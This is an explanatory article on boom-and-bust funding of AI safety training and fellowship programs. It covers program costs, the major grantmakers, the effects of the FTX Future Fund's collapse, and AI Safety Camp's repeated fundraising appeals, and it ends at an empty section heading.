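# Boom-and-bust funding in AI safety training and fellowship programs

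## How AI safety training programs work and who pays for them

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Most newcomers enter the field through courses, bootcamps, camps and fellowships. These training programs charge participants little or nothing and depend largely on grants. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, Zurek (2026) calls fellowships the default way in for researchers and expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish one in 2026.

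A few funders supply most of the money, and the supply has been uneven. A boom is a rise in available money large enough to change whether cohorts run, how large they are, or whether participants receive a stipend. (A cohort is the group that goes through one round of a program together; a stipend is money for living costs during it.) A bust is a fall large enough to affect any of these. A grant that arrives two weeks late doesn't count as a bust, nor does a budget cut that only reduces catering. One program can be in a bust while total giving to the field rises, and this has happened.

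### What the programs do

The programs differ mainly in how much time they take, and their costs depend on that. Introductory courses take the least time. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, for example, takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two or three hours, then join an expert-led video call with about eight others. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022.

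In a weekend hackathon, participants attempt a small project in two or three days. Apart Research, a nonprofit that specializes in the format, scheduled one on "swarm alignment" for 6–8 November 2026, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026).

Skills bootcamps teach a fixed syllabus in person. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week course in London on the machine-learning engineering that safety research requires. Its May–June 2026 round drew 571 applications; 27 people started and 26 finished. Participants guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks, although one said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all. ML4Good (2026) runs a nine-day bootcamp for about 20 people, who normally pay for their own travel.

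AI Safety Camp is the main example of a part-time online camp. Each research lead proposes a project and runs a team, and leads need not be established researchers. Applications to join the next round's teams were open from 13 to 29 November 2026.

Full-time mentored fellowships are the most expensive format. MATS, a nonprofit based in Berkeley and London, runs the largest. Its Summer 2026 program had room for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the experienced researchers who supervise projects. Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Research managers on staff also meet most fellows weekly and help when a project gets stuck. Afterwards, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and roughly 80% of applicants in recent cohorts got one.

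People often do several of these programs in sequence. ML4Good looks for applicants who have already taken a first step such as a BlueDot course, and ARENA (2025) lists MATS among the places its alumni went next. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and has funded BlueDot, ML4Good, MATS and the London office that hosts ARENA. A change in its funding priorities could therefore affect several stages of the same career path at once.

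### What a cohort costs

An online course needs staff, software and discussion leaders. A residential program needs staff, an office, housing, food, flights, visas and computing (rented processors and paid access to AI models).

MATS has published more figures than most programs. When it hosted 60 participants at a time, it estimated that each place cost about $35,000, excluding staff time. Later, while raising money for 2026, its co-lead Ryan Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 in the forum thread *What would your organisation do with extra funding*. At that rate, 120 fellows would cost about $4.9 million, excluding any fixed costs.

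Program spending is shifting toward computing. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, or about $19,200 over the program, plus housing, meals and travel. Fellows on technical tracks also get a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month. A fellow who used all of it would spend about $48,000 over the program, two and a half times the stipend.

Budgets capture mentors' time less well than any other cost. Mentors give at least an hour a week, and those at the Alignment Research Center, which takes MATS fellows, often give two or three. Mentors also read applications and interview candidates before the program begins. Many of them work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so their employers are in effect donating part of their salaries.

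Organizers can't cut much of these costs late. Salaries and office rent continue whether or not a cohort arrives, and group housing gets harder to find the longer organizers wait. ARENA's summer 2026 participants lived 40 minutes from the office, in a season when demand for group accommodation in London pushes up prices. Shortly before offers go out, organizers can still change the number of places, the stipend, the computing allowance and the travel money. Even small sums can change the number of places. Donations through the fundraising site Manifund let MATS add 8.5 participants in winter 2023–24, at about $22,400 each. That is well below the $35,000 average, presumably because MATS had already paid for much of what an extra person uses.

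### Who pays, and how they decide

Zurek thinks Coefficient Giving likely supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Its capacity-building team funds training. Asya Bergal, a member of the team, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that it has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Organizations can apply at any time. In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Coefficient Giving promises to make most decisions within three months.

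Bergal argues that spending on training multiplies impact, because someone who draws an equally talented friend into the field for a whole career has probably done more good than by spending the same hours on research. Her evidence includes a 2023 survey in which 60% of 329 respondents named something the team was funding among the top four influences on their careers. The survey offers only limited support for fellowships. The team surveyed people who already worked in the field or seemed likely to, so those who took the same programs and left are mostly missing. The most common answers were university groups (25%) and the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours (20%); only 2% named MATS, which was young at the time. A list of influences also doesn't show how much difference a program made compared with what its participants would have done without it.

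The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) works more slowly. A round takes six to eight months, and the money follows the announcement of results. Smaller "speculation grants" come faster, usually within a month of approval. Most of the money SFF directs comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its "S-Process", several recommenders evaluate the applications, the funder decides how much weight to give each recommender, and an algorithm turns their rankings into grants. The recommenders change from round to round, so different people evaluate a program when it reapplies. SFF closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and expected to announce results in September. It estimated that it would give $20–40 million across all its 2026 rounds, some of which concern climate change and animal welfare.

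Small projects usually applied first to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pooled donors' money and relied largely on part-time managers with other jobs in the field. From 2017 on, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, according to its parent organization, EA Funds, or a little over $40,000 each on average. It moved to fixed application rounds in early 2025, according to the fund's *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round* (2025). In summer 2026 the managers decided to close it. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they did so because other funders had arrived, they had work they thought more valuable, and the unusual grants they liked best created legal trouble for their host organization. About $2.8 million of the remaining money goes to existing applications and similar projects, and about $0.9 million goes to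 a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which accepts applications at any time and typically makes grants of less than $150,000.

On Manifund, projects raise money in public. Donors can give directly, and Manifund also gives budgets to "regrantors", individuals who choose grants on their own judgment. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Regranting can be quick and suits a new project or a few extra places, but it is too small to sustain a large residential program. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* puts the total for all years at $5.1 million, about the cost of one MATS cohort.

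AI companies pay for fellowships out of their own budgets, so no outside grantmaker has to approve them. Anthropic, for example, gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for computing, and its own researchers serve as mentors. Company and nonprofit programs also overlap. Some mentors in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, a five-month program in Berkeley, take part through Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowships. For most of 2022, the FTX Future Fund also funded AI safety training programs.

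### Runway, the funding bar and conditions on grants

Runway is how long an organization or person can continue on the money already in hand. An organization can have runway without having enough money to run its next program. MATS once reported an Open Philanthropy grant that covered 12 months of runway but excluded the cost of another cohort. Without other donors, MATS could have kept its staff for a year but would have had no new cohort for them to train.

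Whether a program can save some of its income for a bad year depends on what its grants allow, so two programs with the same income can be in quite different positions. General support, which MATS asked for on Manifund, is money an organization may spend as it sees fit. Other grants pay for one cohort or project, such as the two totaling $2,321,550 that Open Philanthropy recommended for research in MATS's winter 2024–25 round.

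The funding bar is the quality a proposal must reach to get a grant. It rises when a funder has less money or when more good proposals compete for the same amount. An application that would have passed in March can fail in September even if reviewers think just as well of it, so a rejection may not reflect a program's quality. The bar can also fall. The LTFF's managers liked their closing plan partly because it let them spend their remaining money without lowering the bar much.

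In a matching grant, a funder promises to add a set amount for each dollar that other donors give. SFF promised AI Safety Camp one dollar for each dollar donated by 31 March 2026, with up to $50,000 of matching money left. A $10,000 gift would bring the camp $20,000, or only $10,000 once the matching money ran out or the deadline passed. SFF hopes that matching will help groups attract more donors and depend less on SFF. But the organizer gets the matching money only if others donate, so the promise of a match would rarely be enough to secure a lease.

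### An illustrative calendar for a January cohort

The calendar below is an illustration. It describes an invented twelve-week fellowship with 30 places that starts in mid-January.

| When | What organizers do | Who has committed by then |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | Apply for grants | Core staff |
| June–July | Recruit mentors, reserve office and housing | Most mentors |
| Late August–September | Take applications | All mentors whose names appear in the call |
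| October | Ask mentors to read applications and interview | Mentors, now with many hours spent |
| Early November | Send offers | Applicants, as they accept |
| November–December | Arrange visas, flights and leave from jobs | Fellows, often at a cost to themselves |
| Mid-January | Start the program | Everyone |

The autumn dates are based on real programs. MATS closed applications for its January 2027 cohort on 6 September, gave mentors October and early November to review them, and planned to make final offers in early to mid-November. Astra took applications for its January 2026 cohort from 28 August to 26 September and sent acceptances on 6 November.

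An organizer who wants Coefficient Giving's answer before opening program applications in late August should apply for funding by late May. One who depends on SFF's main round has to apply in April and will still open program applications before the September announcement.

Suppose the grant decision is delayed until mid-November. By then, the program has been paying its staff from reserves since spring, and the mentors have chosen their fellows. Organizers can make offers that depend on the grant, but this asks people to resign from their jobs without knowing whether it will come through. They can wait to send offers, but MATS and Astra send theirs in the same weeks, so the strongest applicants may go elsewhere. Or they can postpone the program to spring and hope the mentors are still available.

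A partial grant can reduce a program's places by a larger share than its budget, because staff and office costs are already committed. Suppose a program for 30 fellows has a budget of $1.5 million, with $600,000 for staff and office and $30,000 for each fellow, including a $16,000 stipend. If the funder awards $1 million, $400,000 remains after the fixed costs. That is enough for 13 fellows, so losing a third of the money removes more than half of the places. The organizers could instead keep all 30 fellows and pay no stipends, which would save $480,000 and nearly close the gap, but then only people who can afford three months without income would come. If the funder awards nothing, the cohort does not run.

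Shorter programs can cope better with late funding. ARENA opened applications for its 2026 summer round on 24 February, sent decisions on 15 April and began the program on 25 May, three months after applications opened. A bootcamp on that timetable could get its money in mid-November and still start in February. Short notice also causes problems for these programs, however. ARENA gave the 35 people it selected about six weeks' notice, and eight could not come.

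## The 2022 expansion and the collapse of FTX

In late February 2022, the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, opened the FTX Future Fund to support projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund's team planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought they could, in principle, give away $1 billion. Less than nine months later, FTX was bankrupt and the team had resigned.

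### What the Future Fund paid for

The Future Fund tried to give money away quickly. It held an open call for three weeks, received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69 of them. It also gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. By mid-June, according to the fund's first public update, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Fortune (2022) reported that the total had reached $160 million by 1 September.

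AI accounted for 76 of the grants in the June update and about $20 million, although some money for training may sit under other headings. The fund announced these awards to programs that trained people for AI safety or recruited for it:

| Program | Award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $5 million | Scholarships and a summer program for high school students |
| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | Nine-week summer course for up to 100 students |
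| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Part of two directors' salaries, and costs of a physical camp |
| AI Safety Support | $200,000 | Coaching, events and research training |
| Apart Research | $95,000 | Setting up the organization |
| Artificial Intelligence Summer Residency Program | $60,000 | Six-week residency in Berkeley |

An announced award is not proof of payment, and some of this money may never have arrived.

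By far the largest award went to the Atlas Fellowship (2022), a program at the edge of the field. It offered about 100 high school students $50,000 each, plus an all-expenses-paid summer program, and it aimed at high-impact careers in general. Despite its name, it was not a mentored research placement. Open Philanthropy also contributed $5 million. Without Atlas, the awards in the table total only about $1.1 million.

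The best evidence of FTX's funding for the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, comes from the bankruptcy court. In a motion of 25 October 2023, FTX's new management said the company had transferred at least $6.5 million to the center in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). That total covers the whole organization, so it doesn't show how much was spent on student programs.

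The fund also made more than 30 grants, of $1,450 to $175,000, to individuals who were building skills or changing careers. More than 20 university students got $3,000 to $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. Nearly half of the fund's grants were under $50,000, and these totaled about $2 million. Small grantees like these were unlikely to have reserves.

### How the collapse reached training programs

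FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The day before, the Future Fund's five-member team, which included Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, had resigned and warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. Organizers of January cohorts would have been sending offers around then, and those who had counted on a Future Fund grant now had no money to fund the places they were offering.

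Programs that had already received Future Fund grants, all made less than nine months before the bankruptcy, risked having to return some of the money. When a US company goes bankrupt, its estate, which gathers what is left for the creditors, can sue to recover some of the company's earlier payments, in what lawyers call a clawback. Gifts are an obvious target because the insolvent company received nothing of equal value in return.

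Grantees could not count on FTX money that they might have to return. AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 to cover possible clawback claims. In June 2023 it had to freeze a year's salary for three staff, and its operations coordinator left. The Alignment Research Center set aside the $1.25 million it had received from FTX and had returned it by 2024, according to the copy of its statement in Longterm Wiki's *Funding from FTX*. The center acknowledged that returning the money was harder for groups that had already spent it. A training program spends most of a grant within months on rent, food and stipends, and it cannot reasonably ask former participants to return their stipends.

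The uncertainty lasted a long time. FTX's new managers were still trying to find out about the payments to the Center for AI Safety almost a year after the bankruptcy. The center had refused their request for information, as PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* reported, so they asked the court for a subpoena. (A subpoena for documents is not yet a demand for repayment.)

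Some grantees hoped Open Philanthropy would promise to cover any clawbacks, but its staff replied that they didn't expect to offer this. One commenter on the forum pointed out that such a promise could backfire, since creditors are more willing to sue someone who has an insurer.

In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy invited people to apply for new money through a short form if their FTX grants had never arrived, or if they had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. It promised to consider the value of continuity but warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered bridge grants of under $10,000, funded partly with its staff's own money. When it closed applications, it referred people to Open Philanthropy and SFF.

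The remaining funders therefore had more applicants, including many with no connection to FTX who now had one fewer place to apply. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its "longtermist" areas, which were AI risk, biosecurity and building the community of people who work on such problems. It kept its existing promises and still made some urgent grants. FTX's collapse was one reason for the pause. Open Philanthropy's capital had also shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, and its spending had been rising as the field grew.

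To set a new bar, Open Philanthropy staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, together with some made by FTX's funders, according to which they would keep if they could make only one of any two. They divided the list into tiers and estimated how much they could spend each year if their capital was to last 20 to 50 years. They then set the bar where the rate of spending on the tiers above it would roughly match that estimate. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, published in January 2023, reports that about 40% of the past grantmaking by dollars would clearly have qualified under the new bar and another 30% would have qualified under some conditions. It suggests 55% as a point estimate of the share that would have qualified.

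Open Philanthropy discontinued more grants than usual, but it still expected its total longtermist giving to stay flat or rise. When it ended a grant, it tried to give the organization time to plan.

This indirect effect was probably larger than the direct one. Excluding Atlas, the Future Fund had promised the programs in the table about $1.1 million. The higher bar applied to every program that asked Open Philanthropy for money, whether or not it had dealt with FTX.

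### The Long-Term Future Fund's shortfall

For small projects, the change was clearest at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fund received an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Its income was uncertain because Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of its money in 2022, was changing how it gave, and donations from individuals had fallen. Caleb Parikh (calebp on the forum), who ran EA Funds, attributed the fall in donations partly to weaker crypto and technology stocks.

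On 3 July 2023 LTFF had $992,870.53 in reserve. It had been spending about $1 million a month that spring, so the reserve would cover roughly one month. The managers wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year.

They had already raised their bar at the end of 2022. Judging by their own ratings, 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would have missed the new one. In 2023 they went further and put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants that were above the new bar. These were applications the managers thought good enough to fund. As a rough illustration, take 100 grants like those of early 2022. About 72 would clear the higher bar, and the hold would leave about 43 with money. (This assumes that the managers' ratings were consistent and that the mix of applications had not changed.)

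Not everyone knew about the hold. In the comments under the Long-Term Future Fund report, someone who had applied at the end of April said they had emailed twice in four months without an answer. A member of the fund's staff apologized. Another commenter said they had just spoken to an applicant who had never heard of the hold. Silence can be worse than rejection for a person who needs a stipend, because a rejected applicant at least knows to look for other work.

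The managers also reconsidered how much to pay people. Oliver Habryka, one of them, had used "industry pay minus 30%" as a rule of thumb, and had recommended $220,000 to support one established researcher for a year. After FTX collapsed, Habryka thought it plausible that the field should accept lower stipends and lose some talent to cope better with funding shocks, but was very unsure. Greater public concern about AI might bring in new donors and end the funding shortage. It might also bring in more researchers and lower pay without funders deciding to cut it.

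### The match and what it was for

In August 2023, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to EA Funds with donation matching. For six months, it would add $2 for every $1 that other donors gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, up to $3.5 million. It made the same offer to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports community projects.

The new arrangement was meant to make the funds more independent as much as to raise money. Open Philanthropy had been covering all of EA Funds' operating costs, and the chairs of both funds worked at Open Philanthropy, so an applicant it turned down might next apply to a fund chaired by one of its employees. Under the new arrangement, the chairs would step down, and the size of Open Philanthropy's contribution would depend on how many other people thought LTFF worth supporting. Parikh hoped that small projects would rely less on a single funder and that people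 would feel freer to disagree with it. To avoid replacing one dominant donor with another, Open Philanthropy would not match gifts from funders who gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year.

LTFF received $300 for every $100 donated, but the field gained less than that because the match mostly changed who chose the grants. Claire Zabel, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's relationship with LTFF, wrote that the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to other grantmaking projects in the same longtermist portfolio.

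Parikh put LTFF's funding gap at $1 million a month. At the rate of giving at the time, donors would contribute about $120,000 a month and the match would bring that to $360,000, leaving $640,000 of good projects unfunded. Another $213,000 a month from donors would close the gap if Open Philanthropy kept matching, but the match would then total about $4 million over six months, $500,000 more than it had offered.

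By 21 December 2023, donors had given the $1.75 million needed to use up LTFF's whole match, bringing the fund $5.25 million in all. Parikh had forecast about $2.2 million for the full six months. The EA Infrastructure Fund had drawn only $1.3 million of its match by the same date. It is less clear how many of the suspended grants LTFF eventually paid. Asya Bergal, the outgoing chair, had expected to make "several" of them once the fundraising was over.

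### Did the boom do lasting harm?

One criticism of the 2022 boom is that it drew people into careers that nobody could then pay for. There is good evidence that it drew people in. Recruiting newcomers was one of the Future Fund's stated goals, and its quick decisions sometimes changed people's plans. A regrantor came across a paper by Braden Leach, a law student with a pending offer from a law firm, and recommended a grant for him to work full-time on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted. The fund also made career grants in AI safety this way. Applications to LTFF nearly doubled between late 2021 and 2022, and FTX was solvent for most of 2022.

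There is much less evidence about what happened to these people afterwards. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had to drop out when FTX funding fell through, according to an April 2023 Reuters story summarized on Longterm Wiki. AI Safety Camp has written that it lost its coordinator. The other evidence is mostly recollections in forum comments. The person who closed AI Safety Support, a training organization that had received a Future Fund grant, commented under Parikh's post that their experience with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision. The complaint was about how the funder had treated its applicants, so it doesn't establish that the 2022 money had made the organization grow too large.

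OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and many people who had never heard of the Future Fund became interested in AI safety. They too needed stipends in 2023, and they made up part of LTFF's longer queue. Nobody has published a count that separates them from people recruited during the boom.

A proper test would follow the people who took career grants in 2022 and compare them with similar people who didn't get one. The open call would have been a good place to start, because reviewers thought about 340 applications deserved fairly close consideration and the fund paid for about 60 of them, leaving some 280 near misses as a comparison group. No such study seems to exist. There is good evidence that the collapse interrupted careers and cost some people months of income. It may also have left the field with fewer or worse researchers than it would have had without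 the boom, but the opposite is also possible, since some of those who arrived in 2022 may have found other funding and stayed.

Several programs survived the collapse. Open Philanthropy gave Atlas $1.8 million in general support in December 2022, weeks after FTX failed, and another $2 million in 2023. This is the clearest documented case of another funder replacing Future Fund support. Atlas still stopped running its fellowship in November 2023, according to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*. Since it had received $3.8 million after FTX failed, the loss of the Future Fund at most partly explains why the fellowship ended.

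The number of others that Open Philanthropy rescued is less clear. Five months after its call to stranded grantees, a commenter asked how many grants had resulted, and nobody answered in that thread. MATS, which had received $316,000 from LTFF in June 2022, kept growing. Apart Research outlived the fund that had helped start it. AI Safety Camp had $99,000 left from SFF but could spend it only on participants' stipends, so two of its organizers ran the next edition as volunteers.

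## AI Safety Camp: repeated appeals to stay open

Those two volunteers ran AI Safety Camp's ninth edition in early 2024. The camp first ran in 2018, before most of today's training programs existed. Since FTX collapsed, the camp's organizers have warned more than once that the next edition might not happen, but so far each one has. They include their budgets in their public appeals for money, so readers can follow in some detail what a small program does when its income swings from year to year.

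### How the camp works

The third camp took place in a Spanish hotel, and the fourth moved online when the Covid pandemic began. The camp now runs online for three months, from January to April, and participants join from home while studying or working.

Research leads became central with the eighth edition, in 2023. A would-be lead submits a proposal, which can build on someone else's idea. For the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp promised at least one call to every would-be lead who applied on time, and the organizer whose ideas were closest to the proposal helped improve it. The organizers judged only the revised proposal. Once they have chosen the projects, they open applications for team members. Each lead then writes questions for their project, interviews candidates and picks a team.

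Leads must spend at least ten hours a week on their project. Those leading research projects need some research experience, but a year of a PhD or an earlier program such as MATS is enough. The camp also hosts "Stop/Pause" projects, which try to halt or slow AI development. Their leads must have overseen similar work or have a solid plan for recruiting people who have.

This format saves the organizers a lot of work. Reading team applications used to take more of their time than anything else, and they often couldn't tell whether an applicant suited a particular project, though a project lead usually can. The camp also doesn't have to compete with MATS for established mentors, so it can add projects without adding many staff.

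A weak lead can waste a whole team's time. The organizers screen projects lightly, and projects don't compete for places. Linda Linsefors, who ran the camp with Remmelt Ellen until 2025, accepted any proposal with a reasonable plan, no large risk of doing harm, and a theory of change (an account of how the project could reduce the danger from AI). Linsefors argued that participants are adults who can read a project plan and decide for themselves whether to join.

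### The money, edition by edition

The camp had very little money in some years and suddenly received a large grant in others, as Ellen recalls in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*. Ellen thinks the third and fourth editions were the worst. Both had tiny budgets, but Ellen was also burned out during the third and the pandemic disrupted the fourth, so the small budgets may not be the reason. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave the camp $85,000, and another grantmaker, SFP, gave $35,000. The FTX Future Fund awarded the camp a grant in 2022, but the FTX money was frozen, which left the camp unable to pay salaries by the middle of 2023.

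In January 2024, with the ninth edition under way, AI Safety Camp appealed for money to run a tenth. One private donor had given €5,000. Five others had offered $7,000 through Manifund, which would return their money unless the total reached $28,000. Even $28,000 would pay only for a minimal edition, in which the organizers would help the leads get started over two and a half months and then leave them to continue on their own. The organizers had no personal runway left and said they would not run another edition without funding. Individual donors made up the shortfall, and the Manifund total eventually reached $65,500.

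AI Safety Camp drew up two budgets for the tenth edition. The cheap one, $58,000, covered four months' pay for two organizers at $7,000 a month each and $2,000 for software, with no stipends. The normal one, $313,000, covered six months' pay for three organizers and included $185,000 in stipends. The organizers ended up spending $189,000, including $110,000 on salaries and $76,000 on stipends. Only research leads and team members in low-income countries could get a stipend. The camp offered $1,000 each to 42 of those team members and turned down 81 other requests.

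The source of some of this money is unclear. For the 12 months before their next appeal, the organizers listed the $65,500 from Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in speculation grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The total, $103,000, is $86,000 less than the edition cost. Earlier in 2024, the organizers said they had found funds for back pay and the tenth edition's salaries, but they didn't name the source.

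By January 2025 AI Safety Camp was short again. Its fundraiser for the eleventh edition had brought in $6,000 and would fail unless it reached $15,000 by 1 February. The organizers set out what each sum would buy:

| Total raised | What the organizers would do |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | No full edition, but help for 10 projects |
| $40,000 | A full edition with 25 projects and two organizers |
| $70,000 | 35 projects, with a third organizer |
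| $300,000 | 40 projects, with stipends |

Increasing funding from $40,000 to $70,000 adds ten projects. The next $230,000 adds five more, because nearly all of it goes to stipends. When a reader asked whether stipends were worth it, an organizer agreed that they were the least cost-effective part of the camp, taking up about 76% of the full budget and providing perhaps 20% of the value. The organizers therefore made stipends their last funding priority. Research leads and people in low-income countries would be paid first, and everyone else would get a stipend only if a donor wanted to pay for it.

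The fundraiser eventually brought in $45,115. With about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, this was enough for the $40,000 tier but not for a third organizer. When the camp invited proposals for the eleventh edition, in 2025, it had no money for stipends.

SFF then offered to match up to $110,000 in donations. AI Safety Camp planned to spend SFF's share on the eleventh edition, for stipends in low-income countries, teams' expenses and a $10,000 salary raise. According to the organizers, SFF would otherwise have kept the money for a while and then spent it elsewhere. So the match brought the camp extra money, though another group would probably have received it later.

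For its twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp set two funding tiers. The first, up to $126,000, would cover the organizers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. The second, up to $180,000, would add runway so the organizers could plan further ahead. If they reached that tier, they would also look for another organizer. The $180,000 is twice the $90,000 that Ellen asked Manifund's donors for in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, so the tiers probably include SFF's match. In late January 2026, that campaign had raised nothing, with six weeks left to reach its $20,000 minimum.

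No final account of the fundraiser seems to be public, but the edition is going ahead, since Larkin listed the camp among the programs recruiting in November 2026. The organizers want to examine the research assumptions behind proposals more strictly and to help start projects in areas they consider neglected, above all slowing down AI development.

### More applicants on an uncertain budget

| Edition | Team applications | Projects | Known funding |
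|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth (2024) | 222 | 26 | $99,000 from SFF for stipends; nothing for salaries at the time |
| Tenth (2025) | 405 | 32 | $189,000 spent |
| Eleventh (2026) | No figure found | About 29 | $45,115 raised on Manifund, about $21,000 left over, part of SFF's match |

The organizers say the tenth edition's 405 applications were a 65% rise over the ninth, and its 32 projects a 19% rise. Those percentages imply about 245 applications and 27 projects for the ninth edition, slightly more than the table shows. The table's figures come from the winter of 2023–24, so they may not include some late arrivals.

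Counts of the ninth edition's participants differ too. The January 2024 appeal gives 130, and a later comment from the organizers gives about 150. Both can be right if the lower figure leaves out research leads, as the count of 130 does in the study that AI Safety Camp commissioned from Arb Research. Adding one lead for each of the 26 projects would bring the total to 156.

A critic on the forum counted 52 participants in the eighth edition. The camp therefore at least doubled in size in the year when it had no money to pay its organizers. It grew by accepting more people, since the number of team applications had barely changed (229 in 2022, 219 in 2023 and 222 in 2024). If each application came from a different person, about six in ten applicants got onto a team.

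Applications then jumped for the tenth edition, although the camp offered stipends to fewer people. The number of applicants evidently doesn't depend much on whether the camp can pay them. Funding might still affect what kind of people apply, but the application counts don't show that.

### Why funders said no

LTFF had paid for earlier camps, and Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, still thought well of those grants. When the camp applied again for its 2023 edition, Habryka judged it mainly by its research leads and the teams they would run. Almost none of them seemed exciting, and the leads looked much weaker than in past years. Habryka considered funding only the promising teams but, because there were so few, recommended funding nothing.

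The camp usually answers doubters by pointing to its track record, but Habryka objected that this record came from a different program. Under the new format, a project's value depends largely on its leads, so a glowing review from someone who worked with an established mentor in the sixth edition is weak evidence about an edition with less experienced leads.

Linsefors replied that this was one person's opinion and that the refusal came just as AI safety funding fell sharply. Linsefors also wasn't surprised that Habryka disliked most of the list, because any one evaluator will dislike most of the projects at a camp that accepts many kinds, and another evaluator would dislike different ones. Lucius Bushnaq, an alumnus of the sixth edition and the donor of the €5,000, looked briefly at the ninth edition's projects and thought they were no worse on average than the sixth edition's. Neither reply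 shows that the leads were as strong as before, and nobody seems to have published a blind comparison of projects from before and after the change.

The same evaluator had assessed the camp for both LTFF and SFF in the previous round. When the organizers got in touch again for the ninth edition, this person was too busy to evaluate the camp but guessed that most of its projects wouldn't be very interesting. Funding from two seemingly independent sources may therefore depend on one person's taste.

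Open Philanthropy also turned the camp down. In early 2025 a forum post suggested that the camp had become politically impossible to fund because its leaders took part in protests by a group called Stop AI. The head of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, who had evaluated the camp, answered that the protests were not a factor in the decision, and that involvement in protests was quite unlikely to be a significant factor on its own for a training program. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published its reasons.

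The organizers say that for years they hardly applied to Open Philanthropy. They thought its programs were a poor fit because the camp has no university behind it and doesn't try to pick out the most promising young people. They did send a short application in early 2023 to replace their FTX money, but it was unsuccessful.

SFF gave the camp the $30,000 in speculation grants but no main grant in that round. One piece of feedback was enthusiastic. The other gave general reasons for a higher funding bar that had little to do with the camp: SFF had about 100 projects to consider, and money had become tighter after Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationalist community, a neighboring network with many ties to AI safety.

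Austin Chen of Manifund gave $1,000 but hesitated to give more, partly because other donors were holding back and partly because Linsefors was leaving. Chen wondered whether the camp was caught in a loop in which a lack of money drove organizers away, which then discouraged donors. Linsefors replied that the reason for leaving was tiredness with organizing. If enough donors hold back because others are doing so, a program can stay short of money even though none of them has found a fault in it.

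### What the track record shows

The organizers cite at least 43 jobs in AI safety taken by alumni, 10 organizations founded by alumni, and $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began at the camp. Open Philanthropy itself gave $200,000 to one of these projects, which worked on policy and came from the eighth edition. But about two-thirds of the $1.4 million went to just two projects. The policy project received $594,000 in all, and another, devoted to arguing that advanced AI can't be made safe, received $305,000.

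A critic commenting on the January 2024 appeal found only two papers from 2022 or later on the camp's publication list, neither at a top conference, and thought that strong applicants now went to MATS. Bushnaq answered that the list had only eight papers in total, so the rate had hardly dropped. Bushnaq also argued that if people agreed the camp used to be good, paper count had never been a good measure of its quality. Linsefors added that most of the value lies in what people learn, and that alumni have published a great deal since leaving. A later section covers whether open programs like this one catch people whom selective programs miss.

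Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later led a team, credited the camp with a better research direction and useful contacts, but wanted it to filter projects more. The camp has become more selective. For the ninth edition, its organizers rejected about a fifth of the proposals outside the Stop/Pause area. For the eleventh, Robert Kralisch, who had taken over the research projects, accepted 19 of 31 proposals, rejecting nearly two-fifths.

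AI Safety Camp has also dropped its resistance to letting donors choose what to support. Some donors wanted to fund technical research but not advocacy. When a forum reader suggested allowing this, the organizers objected that they spend over half their time on work that serves every project, and that separate fundraising could set projects against each other. By late 2025 the camp was accepting gifts of $5,000 or more for a chosen area. Of the first $20,000 donated toward SFF's match, $15,000 came from two donors who chose Stop/Pause projects, so the option at first attracted supporters of the advocacy work rather than people who wanted to fund only research.

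### Arb Research's estimate of the cost per researcher

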